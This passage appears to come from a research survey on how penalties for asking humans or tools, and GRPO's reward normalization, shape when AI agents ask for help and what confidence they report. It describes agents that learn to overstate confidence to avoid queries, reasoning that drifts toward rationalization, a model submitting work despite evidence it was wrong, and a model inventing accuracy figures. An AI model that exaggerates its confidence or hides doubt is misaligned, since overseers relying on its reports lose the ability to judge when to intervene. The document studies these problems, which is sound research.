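Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the belief below which the average update favors asking. Suppose the mentor is always right, and the agent asks in exactly two of its eight attempts and guesses in the other six. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the average update would favor asking exactly when the agent's belief is below 1 − c, which matches the asking rule. The table shows the belief at which the average update changes direction when GRPO also divides by the standard deviation.

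| Charge | Threshold under the asking rule | Threshold under GRPO if each guess is right or wrong independently | Threshold under GRPO if all six guesses are the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column describes an agent that always picks head-office time when it guesses, so its six guesses are either all right or all wrong. Whatever the charge, the askers get −1.73 if the guesses are right and +1.73 if they are wrong. On average, the update therefore favors asking only when the belief is below 0.5.

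A developer might set the charge at 0.2 to match the overseer's cost per query. GRPO would then train the agent as if the charge were between 0.3 and 0.5. As the earlier calculations showed, an agent whose cost is higher than the overseer's gains by overstating its confidence. GRPO's division can create that gap even if the developer has set the charge correctly.

In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in models that may decline to answer. In one of their examples, a right answer earned 1, a wrong one lost 4.5 and declining earned 0, so a model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.82. Once answers were so rare that a group contained at most one, the size of the penalty no longer mattered and the threshold moved to 0.5.

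### Variants that preserve the size of the charge

The simplest fix is to leave out the division by the group's standard deviation, as a variant called Dr. GRPO does. In the group of eight failures, the attempts that asked then get an advantage of −0.0075 with a penalty of 0.01 and −0.375 with a penalty of 0.5. The penalty still discourages asking on a task where guessing also failed, but a small penalty now has a small effect.

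Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, keep the division for task success only. They calculate a separate advantage for the tool-use penalty by subtracting the mean without dividing. If no attempt in the group succeeds, they set this penalty advantage to zero, so the agent would learn nothing about asking from eight failures.

Separating the two rewards does not give a developer control over how strongly the query penalty affects training. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes each reward separately before adding them, and the formulas in *MemCalib* (2026) show that this method divides each reward by its own standard deviation. The size of the penalty therefore cancels in every group, including those with both successes and failures. A developer can restore control by multiplying the penalty's advantage by a weight after the division.

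Leaving out the division may have a drawback. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division adapts the size of each update to the task. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), however, including or omitting it made little difference to a one-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics for 80 steps. That model was rewarded for correct answers, so the result doesn't show what happens when only the penalty on questions differs within a group.

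### Questions that miss the point

When all eight attempts in a group fail, the agent often lacked a fact it needed. The two attempts that asked a question may have asked about the wrong thing, such as the report's file format instead of its time zone. The six that didn't ask also failed, but they get a positive advantage because they avoided the penalty, so the model learns to guess on a task where guessing cannot work.

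A small penalty on questions hardly matters when one attempt asks a question that leads to success. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 and the model makes eight attempts. One asks about the time zone and succeeds, one asks about the file format and fails, and six fail without asking. The successful attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the failed attempt that asked gets −0.40, and the six that didn't ask get −0.37 each. The model then learns to ask about the time zone.

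But an agent may need many tries to find that question. Suppose that guessing always fails and that a question leads to success with probability w. With a penalty of 0.01, asking has a higher expected reward than guessing whenever w is above 1%. But if the agent asks in only one attempt in the group, that attempt's advantage is +2.65 when the question works and −2.65 when it does not, so the average update favors asking only if w is above 50%. If it asks in two attempts, w must still be above about 35%. An agent whose questions work one time in ten would therefore learn to stop asking, even though it can succeed only by asking.

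### When the questions stop

Once questions become rare, the agent has few chances to discover that they help. If it asks in 25% of attempts, only 10% of groups of eight attempts contain no question. If it asks in 1% of attempts, 92% of groups contain none, and the agent cannot learn from those groups whether asking would have been better. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) notes the same limit in its reward for informative questions, which has no effect on an attempt that contains no question. The paper therefore adds a separate bonus for asking when a request is ambiguous (the next section covers rewards of this kind).

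Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which pulls the model back toward its starting point, to keep training from destroying useful habits. Che and colleagues show why this may not preserve a rare action. If the model takes an action with probability a, both the effect of the reward and the pull of the KL penalty contain the factor a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 50% and about 0.01 when a is 1%. Within ten steps of training in their experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve. A larger model also stopped but eventually resumed. The factor applies to any choice between two actions, but these models lost the habit of answering rather than asking. The proof that they drift toward total silence also depends on several conditions that a penalty on questions may not meet.

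The agent also loses information about its own mistakes. Suppose the automatic check on the sales report tests only whether the code runs. In six of eight attempts, the agent assumes head-office time. In the other two, it asks, learns that the company uses each customer's local time, and writes a correct report. All eight pass the check. The two correct reports each get −1.73 because the agent asked a question, and the six wrong ones each get +0.58. Training strengthens the false belief and discourages asking, the only action that could have corrected it. Random audits could supply the missing feedback (see the section on how to reward honest reports).

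### How the penalty reaches reported confidence

If a rule outside the agent sends a query whenever reported confidence is low, the penalty acts directly on the report. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the agent fails a task eight times, reporting 0.7 twice and 0.85 six times. The reports of 0.7 trigger queries and get an advantage of −1.73, while those of 0.85 get +0.58. Training therefore raises the agent's reported confidence on the task, even though every attempt failed.

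A Brier penalty with a weight of 1 would push the other way. After a failure, a report of 0.85 loses about 0.72 and a report of 0.7 loses 0.49. The lower report scores better as long as the query charge is below the difference of about 0.23. Above that, the higher report scores better, and the division again gives −1.73 and +0.58.

If asking is a separate action from reporting confidence, a penalty on asking can affect the report only indirectly. One possible route is through the text before a question, which is likely to express doubt. GRPO usually gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a negative advantage makes both the question and the expressions of doubt less likely. The model's reported confidence might then rise, because the same parameters produce it. The ordinary PPO runs described earlier make this spillover plausible, since they worsened stated confidence even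 though the model wasn't asked for it during training.

The agent might also learn to write reasoning that justifies going ahead, and then report the confidence this reasoning seems to support. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that when instructions conflicted with what training had rewarded, models' reasoning shifted during training from genuine consideration toward rationalization. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) warns that reinforcement learning can make the confidence of tool-using agents uninformative or strategic. Neither result comes from penalizing questions, so both indirect routes remain conjectures.

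### Penalties on searching

The best measurements of such a penalty's effects come from agents that use search engines or zoom in on images. Developers have good reason to penalize this tool use. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, trained a search agent with a reward for correct answers only. By step 50 it searched on almost every question, including ones it could answer from memory. Eventually about half of its searches came after it had found enough evidence.

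Unnecessary searches take time and money, and irrelevant results can mislead the agent. Yan, Tong and colleagues cut the share of questions on which their agent used a tool from 98% to 2%, and its accuracy improved. Their method compares the number of tool calls only among correct attempts, so a wrong attempt gets no credit for making fewer calls.

Cruder penalties have produced worse results. *ProMMSearchAgent* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of one model trained to answer questions about images. One version earned a reward for correct answers and proper formatting. A second had the same reward, except that using any tool reduced the credit for a correct answer by 10%. The third, also called ProMMSearchAgent, had no such penalty and earned a bonus for using a tool when it needed one and for answering directly when it did not. The table shows accuracy and, in brackets,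 the share of questions on which the agent used a tool.

| Question set | No penalty | 10% penalty | Bonus for the right choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FVQA-test | 61.6% (99.9%) | 56.9% (83.4%) | 62.4% (88.1%) |
| InfoSeek | 52.1% (100%) | 49.7% (83.2%) | 55.3% (90.3%) |
| SimpleVQA | 58.5% (99.0%) | 54.7% (63.4%) | 58.6% (74.7%) |
| LiveVQA | 32.3% (100%) | 29.1% (88.4%) | 32.5% (94.0%) |
| MMSearch | 58.5% (100%) | 48.2% (91.2%) | 55.2% (96.7%) |
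| Average | 52.6% (99.8%) | 47.7% (81.9%) | 52.8% (88.8%) |

The researchers call the penalized agent "tool-shy". On average, the share of questions on which it used tools was 18 percentage points lower, and its accuracy was 5 points lower. Skipped searches may not explain the whole loss, because accuracy on MMSearch fell by 10.3 points although the agent skipped tools on only 8.8% of the questions. That set has just 171 questions, so the difference could be due to chance, but the penalty may also have made the remaining searches worse.

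Xu and colleagues tried weaker penalties. Without a penalty, their agent searched on 98.7% of questions and got 53.3% right. A 10% penalty of the same kind reduced searching to 45.0% of questions and accuracy to 49.9%. Halving the penalty to 5% barely helped. The agent still searched on fewer than half of the questions and got 50.5% right.

That agent did worse even when scored by its own reward. Under the 5% penalty, the unpenalized agent would have earned at least 0.506 per question on average, because it got 53.3% right and would have kept at least 95% of the credit for each. The penalized agent could have earned at most 0.505, and only if it had never searched on a question it got right. An agent that responded sensibly to the penalty would have done at least as well as one that ignored it. The difference is small and comes from test questions the agents had not trained on. But it fits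 the cancellation argument, in which shrinking the penalty does not proportionally shrink the push against searching.

*Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in agents that watch live video. The agents could often guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question from blurry frames, so a penalty on tool use made guessing more rewarding than looking closely.

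### Charging only for unnecessary searches

Several remedies avoid penalizing searches that the agent needed. The simplest is to penalize only correct attempts. *LightSearcher* (Lan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records the fewest searches that have led to a correct answer on each question so far, and reduces the reward only when a correct attempt uses more. Its agent made 39.6% fewer searches than a strong earlier system, with comparable accuracy.

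Under this rule, when all eight attempts fail, the agent no longer learns to stop searching. Lucky guesses remain a problem. Suppose the agent asks for help in two attempts and succeeds in both, then guesses in the other six with a 70% chance of being right each time. All six guesses are right 12% of the time, and the two attempts in which it asked then get an advantage of −1.73 because asking appears to have been unnecessary.

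Tang and colleagues instead test whether the agent can answer without searching. During training, they run some attempts at each question with search disabled and others with it enabled. If enough attempts succeed without search, they penalize every search on that question. If only attempts with search succeed, they penalize only the searches beyond the smallest number that was enough. Otherwise they apply no penalty. They introduce the penalties only after the agent's accuracy has stopped improving.

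With a 3-billion-parameter model, this agent answered 45.8% of questions correctly using 1.13 searches per question, compared with 43.6% and 1.89 for the most accurate competing method. Accuracy fell to 40.9% when the researchers applied the penalties from the start, and to 42.8% when they judged the need for search only once, before training. Such a judgment becomes outdated because the need for search changes during training. Between steps 100 and 300 of a preliminary run, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. A fixed penalty on all searches led to lower accuracy than no penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250.

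Deciding what counts as necessary is difficult. The bonus in ProMMSearchAgent treats a question as answerable without tools if the original model got it right at least once in eight attempts. A model with a 30% chance of answering correctly on each attempt would pass this test 94% of the time, although 30% confidence is well below most sensible thresholds for answering without asking.

Xu and colleagues remove the search results and the reasoning from a correct attempt, then measure how much less probable the final answer becomes. If the probability hardly changes, the search probably contributed little, and they penalize it. Their agent searched on 79.0% of questions and got 53.2% right, almost matching the unpenalized agent's accuracy with a fifth fewer searches. The measure wrongly classed some answers as poorly supported when they did depend on the search.

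Choosing calls well can matter more than making fewer of them. Peng and colleagues reward an agent for zooming in on an image only if the zoomed view makes the correct answer more probable than either answering immediately or looking at random patches would. Accuracy was 6 to 9 points higher on three sets of questions than with training that rewarded only correct answers, while the number of calls hardly changed (1.78 per question instead of 1.84).

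### How asking a person differs

These studies show that a penalty can suppress useful requests for information. They measured accuracy and tool use but not reported confidence, so they don't show whether a penalty inflates it.

Searching is also an imperfect stand-in for asking. A person's time is scarcer than a search engine's, which strengthens the case for some penalty on questions. Wang and colleagues, whose model of shared human attention appeared in the first section, therefore treat searching and asking as separate choices and include a policy that searches once before it asks. Penalizing questions more than searches can make sense when the agent has a real chance of finding the answer itself.

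Some questions can be answered only by the user. In Li, Wu and Meng's experiments, a simulated user knows what the request means and the agent does not. A search agent can learn facts during training that make later searches unnecessary, but general knowledge won't tell an agent which of two years a particular user meant. Tang and colleagues' tests for unnecessary searches also depend on known answers, which a developer may not have when only the user can say what is correct.

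A search engine also never stops the agent, so the search experiments leave out the reward an agent loses when a mentor forbids its plan.

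## What happened when models were trained to decide whether to ask?

Several groups have trained models to choose between acting alone and asking a person or an expert system. Without this training, models often ask when no answer could help them and fail to ask when a missing fact makes success impossible.

### Asking at a guaranteed loss

You et al. gave seven open-weight models 2,291 multiple-choice questions and let them consult an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point whoever supplied it. The prompt stated the expert's accuracy (60%, 80% or 95%), a fixed penalty for consulting the expert of up to 0.2 points, and a waiting penalty of up to 1.5 points. At the highest waiting penalty, a model that consulted the expert scored −0.5 points or less even if the expert was right, while a model that answered wrongly on its own scored 0. All seven models still consulted the expert, at rates from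 20.8% to 94.1%. In a wider test of 46 models, 16 clearly asked on more than half of the questions at this penalty.

All seven models asked more often on questions where their confidence, measured in a separate prompt, was low. But they responded poorly to changes in the waiting charge and the expert's accuracy. Under the asking rule, raising the waiting charge from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models it increased asking by 12 to 14 points. With no charges, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from −4.3 to +5.6 points.

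Part of the difficulty is combining the numbers. The models could identify the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time, but when they had to work out the better action from their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the penalty for asking, they chose correctly only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Giving them the expected score for each action raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%. However, when You and colleagues added such scores to real science questions, the accuracy of three models' own answers fell by 5.6 to 35.6 percentage points.

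These rates may not be typical of language models. You and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning mode in the main experiment, and they selected models that asked sometimes but not always when there was no penalty. Still, the results suggest that an experiment that only mentions a penalty in the prompt may find no exaggerated confidence simply because the model did not infer what the penalty implies.

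### Thresholds that vary between models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each prompt included a hint of known accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate the case to a human. The researchers used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases.

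| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half of its cases |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% |

A figure above 100% means that, by this estimate, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were always right. The prompts mentioned no penalties, so there was no single correct threshold. But a developer who switched to another model from the same family could receive far more or far fewer questions without changing any penalty. Thresholds for declining to answer also differ between models. Kumaran and colleagues estimated a threshold of 38.6% for one Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, about half of the 77% they found for GPT-4o.

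To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint. If a model then escalated as often as it had with a hint of 85% accuracy, they took 85% as its estimate. Each model's average estimate fell between 76% and 97%, while its average actual accuracy fell between 75% and 80%. The models never stated a confidence. The method also assumes that a model's threshold for escalating stays the same when the hint disappears, so a model that only began escalating less at the same estimated accuracy would look overconfident.

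Confident language can reduce delegation. *Nudgeability* (2026) compares how confident and doubtful language affect whether reasoning models answer or delegate. Across 18 experiments with open-weight models, the median difference in delegation between the two was 20.6 percentage points. Whether a model changed its decision on a problem had little to do with whether it could solve that problem unaided. These results make it more plausible that a penalty could reduce questions by changing the model's reasoning, as suggested earlier, but they do not show that a penalty has this effect.

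### Agents that miss what they need to know

In the study by You and colleagues, every prompt listed the expert as an option, but in ordinary work an agent first has to notice that something is missing. HiL-Bench tests this with tasks in which Trinh and colleagues planted three to five gaps each. They kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking and at least one model usually passed it when given all the facts. A language model plays the human. It supplies a missing fact if the agent asks about it, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

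Many of the gaps appear only as the agent works. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it could ask questions but had only the task description.

The benchmark measures *recall* (R), the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and *precision* (P), the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Ask-F1 combines them as 2PR / (P + R). An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The table shows the results from the original April 2026 paper. An agent passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

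| Tasks | Model | Passed with all facts given | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
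| Programming | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Programming | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Programming | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The agents' pass rates look worse than their questions because passing a task requires every missing fact. An agent that independently resolves each of four gaps 61% of the time will resolve all four only 14% of the time. But recall was also low, especially for the GPT models, which asked between one and two questions per task when the average task had almost four gaps.

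The GPT models mostly failed by forming a wrong belief and acting on it. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes submitted work despite explicit evidence that it was wrong, even when it could ask for help. This happened in 8 of the 20 database failures that Trinh and colleagues attributed to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information. An agent that acts on a wrong belief needs a better one, but an agent that ignores such evidence seems to have the right belief already, so more accurate confidence alone would not make it ask.

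Newer models soon did better. On a later version of the leaderboard, GPT-5.5 passes 32% of the programming tasks and resolves 55% of their gaps, about twice the share GPT-5.4 resolved.

A model can ask unnecessary questions and also fail to ask necessary ones. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests a model on dialogues in which a phrase may refer to more than one thing. Before training, the model asked a question in 51.9% of the dialogues that needed none and didn't ask in 73.9% of the ambiguous ones. It was right 78.2% of the time, slightly less often than when it never asked (79.2%). A higher penalty for asking might have removed the unnecessary questions, but it would not have helped the model notice the ambiguous dialogues.

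### Training on the better decision

You et al. then fine-tuned three small models, Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and SmolLM3-3B, to choose better between answering a question themselves and consulting an expert. They used 800 questions and varied the expert's accuracy and the penalties. Before training, they measured each model's confidence on every question from the probabilities it gave to the answers when the prompt didn't mention an expert. They kept these confidence values fixed throughout training.

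Their main method maximizes

qA + (1 − q)z,

where z is the recorded confidence, A is the expert's accuracy minus the charges, and q runs from 0 to 1 as the model's preference moves from answering to consulting. Suppose z is 0.7, the expert is right 95% of the time and the charges total 0.15. A is then 0.8, so training pushes the model toward consulting. If the charges rise to 0.35, A falls to 0.6 and training pushes the model toward answering. The researchers compared this with training the model to copy the better choice, and with a softer version in which close decisions gave weaker targets.

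The researchers measured *regret*, the expected score of the better action minus that of the action the model chose. On new questions with terms like those in training, regret fell by 59% to 87%, from 0.100–0.129 points per question to 0.016–0.041. When they repeated the prompt that mentioned no expert after training, accuracy had changed by −0.9 to +1.0 percentage points and expected calibration error (ECE) by −0.020 to +0.034.

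This is close to a direct test of whether learning when to ask distorts a model's beliefs. The models learned to take the penalty for asking into account when deciding, and the researchers separately measured their confidence on the same questions before and after training. Training changed the models' decisions a great deal but had little effect on their calibration.

But the experiment gave the models no incentive to exaggerate their confidence. The training target used each model's original confidence, so becoming more confident could not improve the result. The target and the score also used the same charges, as in the earlier case where the agent's cost equals the overseer's. The researchers fine-tuned the models on decisions whose expected value they had already calculated, rather than using reinforcement learning under a query penalty, where a model discovers by trial and error which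 behavior avoids the charge.

Two other choices helped keep confidence stable. All three training methods penalized changes in the answer probabilities under the prompt with no expert, and the researchers later calculated ECE from those same probabilities. The researchers also selected versions of the models whose accuracy under that prompt had fallen by no more than one point, except in one case where no version qualified. The small changes in ECE therefore show that developers can improve decisions while protecting confidence, but not what would happen to confidence without that protection.

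The rise of 0.034 in ECE could be large in relative terms, since ECE for the seven models in the main experiment ranged from 0.018 to 0.059. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so a model that went from slightly underconfident to slightly overconfident could have the same ECE as before. ECE was calculated from answer probabilities, and the trained models did not state a confidence.

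Much of the improvement in decisions did not require the models to understand the penalty for asking. In one control, the researchers showed Qwen3-4B terms that did not match the ones they used to calculate the right decision. Its regret still fell by 56%, compared with 80% under the main method. The untrained models asked far too often when the penalty was high, so learning to ask less often in general can account for a large part of the gain.

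The trained models were also less consistent in their decisions when consulting had the same expected score. Across three combinations of accuracy and penalties that kept this score equal, their decisions differed in 5% to 10% of cases before training and 11% to 31% afterward. When the penalty for waiting was above the training range, SmolLM3-3B did worse than it had before training.

### Letting a rule choose between the answers

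In a separate experiment without training, You and colleagues compared each model's own decisions about when to ask for help with those of an outside rule. Eight models answered 2,000 trivia questions and could consult a larger model, Qwen3-32B, which was right about 64% of the time. The rule consulted the larger model whenever the answering model's stated confidence was too low given the penalty for asking. Both methods chose between the same two stored answers to each question, so only the decisions differed.

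The rule earned 0.180 to 0.273 more points per question than the models' own choices, but a simpler rule that used only each model's average accuracy earned 0.185 to 0.276 more. At any one penalty, this second rule asked for help on every question or on none. The gain therefore came from applying the penalty correctly, and confidence on individual questions added nothing. Gemma-4-E4B-it stated the same confidence for every question, like the flat agent in the first section, and the first rule still improved its score by 0.271.

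This experiment measured stated confidence, but the number had no consequences in the prompt, and no model was trained on the rule's decisions. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the reports would remain useful if reporting low confidence led to a penalty.

### Teaching the calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju first tried prompting. They told models that acting on a wrong prediction carried four times the penalty of escalating, which means a model should act only when it is at least 75% confident in its prediction. Stating the penalties alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of correct decisions from 62.0% to just 63.9%. Letting the model reason without being told the penalties left the share at 61.9%, but doing both raised it to 78.8%. For GPT-5-mini, stating the penalties and allowing more reasoning raised the share from 64.7% to 87.1%.

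They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on written examples of the calculation, which is to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and escalate if the result is greater than 1. With 70% accuracy and an error that costs four times as much as escalating, the result is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, so the model should escalate. After this training, the model made the right decision at least 98% of the time in every test, including on film preferences, a subject the training didn't cover. It also handled new wordings of the costs.

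In these tests the prompt supplied the model's accuracy, so the model did not have to estimate it. When the researchers removed this figure, the model made one up, typically between 75% and 85%, and continued the calculation. These figures were systematically too high, and the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%.

Most decisions stayed correct because many of the cost ratios didn't require a precise estimate of accuracy. If an error costs 50 times as much as escalating, the model should act only when its accuracy is above 98%, so a model that estimates its accuracy at 80% will rightly escalate. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, and the same estimate leads the model to act even when its true accuracy is below the threshold. At that ratio, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

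Of these training experiments, this one comes closest to showing a trained model that fails to ask because it states too high a confidence, although the training did not reward it for avoiding questions. The model had learned a procedure that always starts with an accuracy figure, and it made one up when the prompt contained none. So a model can learn a correct rule for asking without learning to estimate the probability that the rule requires.

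### Making the price an input

Training with a fixed penalty builds one threshold into the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a developer who trains a model to decline questions this way generally has to retrain or replace it when the consequences of errors change.

An alternative is to state the price in the prompt and vary it during training. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, did this with Gemma 2 9B. A simulated user asks something like how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, without saying whether this means the men's or the women's team. The assistant can guess, ask which is meant, or answer for both. Its reward is

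accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the answer).

Accuracy is scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with the correct answer. The prompt states both α and β. If asking would raise expected accuracy by 10 points, the assistant should ask when α is 2 and guess when α is 20, provided its answer would be the same length either way.

The researchers sampled many conversations at each combination of penalties and found the sequence of actions with the highest average reward. They used the average because a guess can earn a high reward by luck. They then fine-tuned the model on the best conversations that followed this sequence, and repeated the process twice with the improved model. The table compares the trained model with the original, which was shown the same penalties and a few examples.

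| Questions | Share asked about, before training | After training | Accuracy before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, ambiguous | 67% | 40% | 16.2 | 19.9 |
| General knowledge, clear | 65% | 26% | 33.1 | 41.3 |
| Financial documents, ambiguous | 18% | 43% | 55.3 | 65.7 |
| Financial documents, clear | 5% | 21% | 69.5 | 79.5 |

Training made the model ask fewer questions where it had asked too many and more where it had asked too few. Before training, the model asked more general-knowledge questions as the penalty for asking rose, much like some of the models You and colleagues tested. After training, it asked fewer as the penalty rose. At penalties it had not seen in training, its rate of asking was between the rates for the nearest ones it had seen.

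With such a model, a developer can raise the penalty α when staff are busy and lower it when they are free. A higher penalty gives the model a legitimate reason to ask less, since it can lower the confidence it requires to proceed without changing its confidence in the guess itself. Berant and colleagues did not measure confidence, so it is unknown whether their model does this or has learned to treat its guesses as more certain when the penalty is high. Stating the penalty in the prompt also doesn't ensure that it matches how much a question actually burdens the user.

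### Paying for questions that help

Trinh and colleagues rewarded the agent for asking questions. Each question about an unresolved gap earned 0.3, and each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1. At the end, the agent also received a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had discovered. No part of the reward depended on whether the agent completed the task.

In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one is worth 0.55 in total, which is 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward. Asking then increases the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above

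0.1 / (0.55 + 0.1) ≈ 15%.

This incentive is generous and gives an agent no reason to hide doubt. Trinh and colleagues used it to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 120 tasks and tested it on 30 others in each domain. Recall, precision and the share of tasks passed all rose. Training on database tasks also improved performance on programming tasks, and vice versa.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone. The improvement in both domains and the rise in precision support this, since asking more questions indiscriminately would not have raised precision. But every task contained at least three gaps, so a model that learned always to ask a few specific questions could also have improved. The tests included no complete tasks, where such questions would have been unnecessary.

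Li and colleagues trained agents with a reward for informative questions. These agents keep no explicit estimate of what the user meant, and the reward for each turn serves as a substitute. An agent trained this way could ask good questions without having a confidence figure for an overseer to check.

In *PACT*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated household robot to decide whether to ask a person about their intentions before helping. The robot's reward depended on whether acting without asking would have been right, and included a penalty, c, for asking.

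| | Acting alone would be right | Acting alone would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Robot acts alone | 1 | −1 |
| Robot asks | −c | 1 − c |

This pays for necessary questions and subtracts their cost, as intended. But it also judges questions by information the robot did not have when it asked. If p is the chance that acting alone would be right, acting earns 2p − 1 on average and asking earns 1 − p − c. Asking is better when

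p < (2 − c) / 3.

With a penalty c of 0.2, the robot should ask only when its belief p is below 60%. But suppose a person values right help at 1 and wrong help at −1, and always gets the right help after answering a question. Asking is then worth 1 − c, or 0.8, to that person whether or not it was necessary, so the robot should ask whenever p is below 90%.

The difference arises because the robot loses all credit for success when a question turns out to have been unnecessary. Even with no penalty for asking, it would do best to ask only when its confidence was below 67%. If an outside rule decided when to ask by comparing the robot's reported confidence with the person's threshold of 90%, the robot would gain by exaggerating any confidence between 60% and 90%. This would happen because of how the reward defines a necessary question, even though the penalty for asking was set correctly.

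He and colleagues had their robot choose directly whether to ask, rather than using reported confidence in this way. In their simulations, the version trained with reinforcement learning helped accurately while asking less often than a version that learned from examples in its prompt, which asked the most. They also tested a supervised version that estimates a probability of asking and compares it with the penalty for a question divided by the penalty for an error. This probability does not measure doubt, because the training loss changes in proportion to it, which makes the best value in any situation 0 or 1, depending on which action has the smaller penalty.

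In another robotics experiment, the estimates of competence did come from outcomes. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) trained a tunnel-exploring robot to alert its operator when it needed guidance. The robot learned when to send an alert through reinforcement learning on recorded missions. The researchers also trained separate parts of the same network to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much an intervention would help, using what had happened as the training target.

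With this arrangement, a penalty on alerts does not directly reward the robot for distorting its prediction of its own progress. The penalty could still affect the predictions indirectly, because predictions and alerts share earlier parts of the network. In a study with 20 people supervising a real robot, the predictions remained accurate. The robot averaged 10.7 alerts per session, compared with 17.0 under a fixed rule based on movement and progress. It also explored more ground, and the operators reported a lower workload. Jiang and colleagues also measured the value of asking directly by replaying 40 situations in simulation with and without human help. Help added 7.7 square meters of exploration on average.

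Reinforcement learning can make a model stop asking useful questions when each question reduces its reward. *When to Ask, When to Answer* tested this kind of penalty in a dialogue experiment. In one training run with GRPO, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 dialogues. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that required two or three. A model trained with ArCHer, another reinforcement learning method, asked the right number of questions in 64.7% of the dialogues that needed two, compared with 89.1% for a model that had learned by imitating correct decisions. Most of the ArCHer model's errors came from answering one question too soon. GRPO's way of rescaling rewards is therefore unlikely to fully explain why the models asked too few questions.

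### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have varied the penalty for asking for help during reinforcement learning and also measured the agent's belief separately from the confidence it reported. Each of the main training experiments lacks at least one of these features.

| Study | Training | Did the price of asking vary? | Confidence measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Fine-tuning on the better decision | Yes, in the prompt | Answer probabilities before and after training; stated confidence only in untrained models |
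| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Fine-tuning on written calculations | Yes, in the prompt | None elicited; the trained model invented accuracy figures when it had no hint |
| Trinh and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | No | None |
| Berant and colleagues | Repeated fine-tuning on the best conversations | Yes, in the prompt and the reward | None |
| He and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | No | None stated by the robot |
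| Jiang and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on recorded missions | No | Predictions of progress and of the benefit of help; no stated confidence |

Researchers have varied penalties on other kinds of requests. *Translate-R1* (2026) compares several ways of penalizing a model for using a translation tool, including a fixed penalty per call and a penalty that applies only when enough attempts without the tool succeed. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) tests several penalties on tool use and finds that a moderate one improves performance, while very large ones can reduce accuracy. Like the search experiments described earlier, both papers judge the penalties by performance and tool use, so they leave the same question open.

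*The Confidence Dichotomy* has the opposite limitation, since it measures the confidence of tool-using agents but does not vary a penalty. Its results suggest a complication for any experiment that does both with a search tool. Agents with web search were more overconfident than agents without it, whether or not they had been trained with reinforcement learning, while tools that ran code reduced overconfidence. A penalty that made an agent search less might therefore reduce its overconfidence while also rewarding it for exaggerating its confidence, and the two effects could partly cancel out. Asking a person who knows the answer may not increase overconfidence in the same way, because the paper attributes the problem to noisy and ambiguous search results.

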